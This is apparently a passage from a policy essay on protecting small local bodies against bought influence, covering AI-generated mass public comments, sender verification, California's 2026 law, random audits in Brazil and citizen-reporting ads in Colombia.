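The obstacle seems to be lack of interest. Only 18% called the issue very or extremely important, 45% didn't know when their own district voted, and more people cared about school cafeteria food. So the choice of election date is itself a low-salience decision. A group that benefits from off-cycle elections may need little effort to keep them, since few voters would punish a state legislator for doing nothing.

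A supermajority rule within a council or board also increases the number of votes a buyer needs. In Dal Bó's model of committee bribery, a buyer can no longer capture the committee for almost nothing if its decisions must be unanimous. But a buyer who wants to block a measure then has to win over only one member. Such a rule suits a body that gives away public land better than one that regulates polluters, because a polluter usually wants the body to do nothing.

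### Weighing reasons instead of counting comments

Large numbers of fake comments don't help a campaign if officials ignore how many comments they receive. American federal agencies can already do this. Marcum and Paine (2026) point out in *How Many Comments is a Lot?* that the law on federal rulemaking doesn't require agencies to consider the volume of comments. Marcum and Paine, who both used to read and answer public comments in federal jobs, also write that a high total can hide the few comments with information that would improve a rule.

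High comment totals still attract press coverage, and until recently anyone could inflate them without AI. Regulations.gov, the main federal website for comments, asked people who attached a file how many people or organisations they represented. It then added their answer to the public total, up to 999,999 per comment. Marcum and Haddad (2026), in *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*, describe testing this on a proposal with 310 comments, where the count passed a million by the next day. Reporters had cited 500,000 comments on a proposed rule about federal grants, when the true number was about 164,000. The agency that runs the site fixed the problem by removing the question on 4 September 2026.

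Ignoring numbers is harder to justify for elected officials, who have good reason to ask what residents want. They could learn more from a poll than from their inbox, because they choose whom to ask. A poll of 1,000 randomly chosen residents has a margin of error of about three percentage points, and no campaign can add answers to it. But polls cost money, and most people may have no opinion on an obscure zoning question.

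In 2021, the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, issued recommendations on mass, computer-generated and falsely attributed public comments. The recommendations cover tests to confirm that a sender is human and software to group identical comments, according to *Improving the Management of Public Comments in a Digital Age* (The Regulatory Review, 2021), an essay by one of the Conference's lawyers. The Conference also encourages agencies to say which kinds of comments would help them most.

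The technical parts of this advice no longer work well. Software that groups identical letters won't catch AI-written letters that all differ, and AI can now pass many of the tests meant to stop it. The advice to tell people what would be useful in a comment holds up better, because it doesn't depend on knowing who or what wrote the comment.

The Conference didn't settle whether mass comments have any value. Some participants wanted agencies to discourage them, since rulemaking isn't a vote. Others argued that they show what the public values and whether people are likely to obey a rule. Free Press' *Pro-Democracy Groups and Leaders Urge Federal Agencies Not to Silence Public* warned at the time against treating ordinary people's comments like fraudulent ones. A resident who signs a form letter may have no technical argument, so an agency that weighs only reasons will give that resident less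 influence and give more to companies that can hire experts.

A bill in the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) would require agencies to label mass comments in a form that people and software can read, and to set policies on computer-generated comments. A Republican introduced it in July, and it went to a committee (PolicySoup, *H.R. 9643 (119th)*, 2026). It will lapse in early January if Congress doesn't pass it first. A label would show that a comment came from a campaign, but not whether the person named on it had agreed to send it.

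### Checking who sent a comment

An agency can ask people whether they agreed, but only five of the 172 people the Los Angeles air district contacted replied. At that rate, an agency would have to contact about 3,400 people to get 100 replies.

Even 100 replies could mislead. Suppose only 5% of the messages were false, but people whose names a campaign had misused were ten times as likely to reply as genuine senders. The expected share of replies reporting a false message would then be

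```
(0.05 × 10) ÷ (0.05 × 10 + 0.95 × 1) = 0.34
```

If five people replied, there would be about a 23% chance that three or more would report a false message, as three did in Los Angeles. A sample check can therefore show that something is wrong and justify an investigation, but it can't measure how many comments are false unless most of those contacted reply.

The air district is considering verifying every sender instead, according to Planning Magazine. A planner quoted there suggests asking only for something simple, such as a ZIP code, because longer forms and the fear of data leaks put people off. But a campaign that has a list of residents' names probably has their ZIP codes too. Another suggestion in the article is to verify people first and then let them comment anonymously. This would protect a tenant who wants to criticise a landlord, if the tenant trusts the agency to keep the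 name secret.

California's law of September 2026 bars anyone from knowingly using AI to falsely represent that a real person took part in a government process, according to the text on GovBuddy. Residents may still use AI for their own comments if they don't send many more than a person ordinarily would. LegiScan's *CA SB1159* (2026) records final votes of 74–0 in the Assembly and 37–0 in the Senate.

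The section with the ban names no penalty and covers only fakes that involve AI. A consultant who typed the letters himself would have to be charged under another law, such as one against identity theft. The law also lets agencies use detection tools that large AI companies must provide. But a California State Assembly committee analysis describes these tools as checking audio, images and video, and most public comments are text.

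The same analysis records objections from two civil liberties groups. Oakland Privacy noted that Californians may comment at local meetings under an alias, without giving a name or address, and that checking for AI could violate their privacy. The First Amendment Coalition feared that an agency could declare a person an AI and ignore their comment or request for records. An official who did this by mistake would be most likely to silence people who rely on AI because they write poorly or have a disability.

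People new to the process could lose out in the same way. The White House's *Modernizing the Regulatory Comment Process* (2024) acknowledged that AI might help someone write a first comment on a regulation, and said its main worry was the combination of computer-generated and mass comments. Checking whether the named sender approved a comment addresses that worry without flagging newcomers who draft with AI, whereas a check for AI writing would flag them and miss forged comments written without AI.

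### AI companies' rules on political use

AI companies can raise the cost of contact by refusing to serve political campaigns, but there is little public evidence of how often they do. In January 2024, OpenAI suspended a developer that built a chatbot imitating presidential candidate Dean Phillips, because its rules at the time barred political campaigning. The bot was easy to find because its makers had publicised it. Campaigns that want a persuasive chatbot can still get one, as the Wisconsin election showed.

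Enforcement would have a limited effect on price anyway. If a ban had forced Chen and colleagues to use an AI service ten times as expensive, each conversation would have cost them $4.13 instead of $3.68, or 12% more. A campaign could also download a model and run it itself, where no company could enforce its rules.

AI companies' rules could do more against fraud than against persuasion. Köbis and colleagues found that models followed an explicit ban far more reliably than a general reminder about honesty. So a rule against writing letters in the names of people who haven't agreed might work better than a broad rule against "deceptive political content". But a model asked to write 10,000 letters often can't verify that the named senders exist or have agreed, and a company's rules don't protect users if the company itself decides to use its chatbot to influence them.

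### Open votes and secret votes

The case for keeping ordinary citizens' votes secret is strong, because they don't answer to anyone for how they vote. The main threat to that secrecy is proof of how someone voted, such as the ballot photos that coordinators checked in Moldova. A ban on photographing ballots would make it harder for people who sell their votes to prove how they voted, and so easier for them to take the money and vote freely, but it wouldn't help against paying people to turn out.

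Residents need public votes to judge their councillors, but public votes also let a buyer check how a councillor voted. This conflict is sharpest where nobody follows the council's decisions. In Dal Bó's model, a committee whose members don't fear losing their seats is almost free to buy when votes are public, but not when they are secret.

That is the best argument for secret votes on small boards, but a secret ballot often wouldn't hide how members voted. Most council votes in California are unanimous, and after a 5–0 result the buyer would know that all five members had voted yes. A buyer can also offer to pay only if the measure passes, which requires no knowledge of individual votes. Secrecy would also leave a reporter who became suspicious two years later with no record of who supported the measure.

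Small bodies therefore seem better off keeping their votes public and getting more people to look at them. AI makes this defence easier, since residents and reporters can use it to search meeting recordings for unusual votes. Members who know that someone might check may be more careful, even if nobody does.

### Random audits in Brazil

The best evidence on raising the expected penalty comes from Brazil, which in 2003 began auditing municipalities chosen at random by public lottery. A team of 10 to 15 auditors spent one or two weeks in each municipality, examining its accounts and checking whether the things it had paid for existed. By February 2015, Brazil had carried out 2,241 audits in 1,949 municipalities.

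Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2017), in *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?*, compared municipalities that had been audited before with those being audited for the first time. An earlier audit reduced corruption by 8% and made later legal action, such as a police crackdown or a conviction, 20% more likely. Avis and colleagues found no evidence that mayors had simply learned to hide corruption better.

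In their model, fear of legal costs accounts for 72% of the reduction. The model also predicts that raising those costs by 10% would reduce corruption by about 9.8%. A 10% increase in the chance of an audit would reduce it by 14.6% among first-term mayors and 9.3% among second-term mayors, who can't run again. These predictions come from a simulation, so they are less certain than the 8% reduction.

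A simple calculation shows why audits might do more where courts already work. In the earlier example of an official who takes $10,000, the briber values staying out of prison at $2 million:

| Chance of conviction before | Price before | Chance if it rises by a fifth | New price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $30,000 | 1.2% | $34,000 |
| 10% | $210,000 | 12% | $250,000 |

The same relative increase adds ten times as much to the price in the second row. If convictions are very rare, making them slightly more common barely deters a buyer.

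The Brazilian audits looked for missing public money, such as payments for unfinished schools or to companies that existed only on paper. A developer who pays a councillor for a zoning vote takes nothing from the city's accounts, so an auditor could check them all and find no sign of the bribe. To catch such a bribe, auditors would need to examine officials' own finances or hear from someone who knew about the deal.

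### Citizen reports in Colombia

Before Colombia's 2019 mayoral elections, Garbiras-Díaz and Montenegro (2022, *All Eyes on Them*) tested whether online ads could get people to report electoral irregularities, including vote buying. They randomly chose some of the 698 municipalities in their sample to receive Facebook ads, which told people about a non-profit's reporting website, urged them to act against irregularities, or did both. The ads reached 4.4 million people.

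The share of municipalities with at least one report rose by 10.6 percentage points, and the share with a report backed by evidence rose by 8.8. Telling people where to report worked better than urging them to report, apparently because many were willing but didn't know how.

More reports could mean either more fraud or more people reporting it, so the study also used other measures of fraud. The chance of news media mentioning an irregularity fell by 5.5 points, with the largest drop in mentions of vote buying. The chance of unusual patterns in the second digits of vote counts, which can be a sign of manipulation, fell by 8.7 points. Experts disagree about how well the digit test detects fraud, but the media measure has different weaknesses and also suggests that fraud fell. Candidates whom residents had rated as more likely than average to cheat lost 2.5 points of vote share.

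Garbiras-Díaz and Montenegro estimate that ads costing $0.70 reduced the vote share of the candidates most prone to cheating by one percentage point at one polling station. Election observers would cost over $500 for the same result. But the ads relied on an existing organisation with a working website to receive reports, and presumably on candidates believing that somebody would act on them. Software could flood such a website with false reports, making it slower and less trusted.

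The table compares these results with others that the Brazilian and Colombian researchers cite.

| Measure | Place | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier random audit | Brazil | Corruption fell by 8% |
| Chance of an audit raised by about 20 percentage points | Brazil, 2009 | Share of purchases with waste or corruption fell by about 20% |
| Certain audit of a local building project | Indonesia | Share of missing money fell by 8 points, from 24% |
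| Ads about a reporting website | Colombia, 2019 | Media-reported irregularities became 5.5 points less likely |
| Text messages about a reporting hotline | Mozambique, 2009 | No clear change in electoral problems |
| Training in how to file complaints | Georgia, 2008 | More complaints, but turnout fell by 5.4 points |
| Radio campaign against vote buying | India, 2014 | Parties that relied on handouts lost about 7 points |

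The failure in Mozambique suggests that a place to report isn't enough by itself. In Georgia, the researchers who ran the trial thought people stayed home because they believed someone was monitoring them and might retaliate. Where people distrust the authorities, a campaign for clean elections can discourage some of them from voting.

### Registers, gift limits and local news

Lobbying registers and gift limits make influence easier to detect, but it's hard to tell how they affect what it costs to sway a local decision. Kang could estimate the return on lobbying because federal reports are detailed, and few towns publish anything comparable. A register that covers only meetings with officials also misses companies that pay for mass emails from residents. The consultant behind the email campaign in Los Angeles didn't say who had paid for it. But if a register covers every organised letter,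 a neighbourhood group with no staff may have to file the same forms as a gas utility.

A gift limit lets a prosecutor prosecute the gift itself, without proving that the official promised anything in return. Such a limit would help most with small favours to local officials. It would have missed nearly all of the money in Ohio's House Bill 6 case, since most of it was spent on politics rather than given to Householder personally.

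Local news makes other defences stronger. In Brazilian municipalities with local media, each additional audit of a neighbouring municipality reduced corruption by 7.5%, presumably because the mayor heard about the audit and worried about being next. Avis and colleagues estimate that the audit programme, including these effects on neighbours, saved 567,135 reais per municipality per year. In Mozambique, newspapers that carried the hotline number, combined with voter education, reduced electoral problems, while the text messages did not.

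News can also help honest officials. EGAP's *How non-partisan social media ad campaigns can improve electoral accountability* describes a Facebook campaign in Mexico that told voters how much irregular spending auditors had found in their municipality. Where the campaign targeted 80% of voters, ads reporting little irregular spending raised the governing party's vote share by 7.9 percentage points. Where ads reported a lot of it, the party's share was 2.4 points lower overall, but that difference could be due to chance. Mayors have more reason to refuse bribes if a clean record can win them votes.

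But more information doesn't always deter officials. When Avis and colleagues simulated telling every municipality about its neighbours' audits, corruption fell only modestly, because some mayors would learn that audits were rarer than they had feared.

### Many small bodies or a few large decisions

A government with a limited budget has to decide whether to spread its defences over thousands of small bodies or concentrate them on the few decisions with the greatest consequences.

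Spending on defences may do more in small bodies because they get so little scrutiny now. Opponents, reporters and regulators already watch a presidential campaign closely, so another million dollars of monitoring would add little. The same money might give hundreds of water districts their first serious inspection. Some defences also cover many small bodies at once. One state law can change the date of all the state's school board elections, and choosing towns to audit by lottery can make officials in thousands of them worry about an audit while the state pays for only a few dozen.

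The case for large decisions is that so much more is at stake. Suppose $1 million could reduce the chance of a corrupt decision by 8%, as in Brazil, either across 1,000 small boards or in one major decision. Each board has a 1% chance per year of making a corrupt decision that costs the public $1 million. The major decision also has a 1% chance of being corrupt, but would cost $5 billion:

```
1,000 small boards:   1,000 × 1% × $1 million × 8%  = $0.8 million saved
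one major decision:   1% × $5 billion × 8%          = $4 million saved
```

On these numbers, protecting the small boards costs more than it saves, and the money is better spent on protecting the major decision. The small boards would be the better choice if the chance of corruption at each were above 5%. The answer would also change if the major decision were already so heavily watched that the same money reduced its risk by only 1%.

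A small body can also make a major decision, as the Los Angeles air board did. Officials who want to protect the most important decisions should rank them by what is at stake and how few people decide, and some regional boards would be near the top. It makes sense to reserve for these decisions expensive measures such as contacting large numbers of commenters or tracing who paid for a campaign. Changing election dates, publishing voting records and running random audits are cheap enough to do everywhere.

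Protecting some places could also push buyers toward others. Corruption fell in the neighbours of audited Brazilian municipalities, but that result may not apply to developers because, unlike a mayor who steals from his own town, they can often move to another town when one council is too closely watched. Researchers could test for this by checking whether suspicious approvals increase in nearby towns after an audit.

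It would be most useful to know how often small bodies make corrupt decisions, but no one has measured this. Court cases aren't enough to estimate it, because they cover only people who were caught. A state could estimate it by picking a few dozen boards at random each year and investigating their most valuable decisions, including who gained from them and any payments to members. The estimate would be a minimum, because even a thorough investigation would miss some bribes. The chance of being investigated would also deter some members from selling their votes, even before the state had its estimate.
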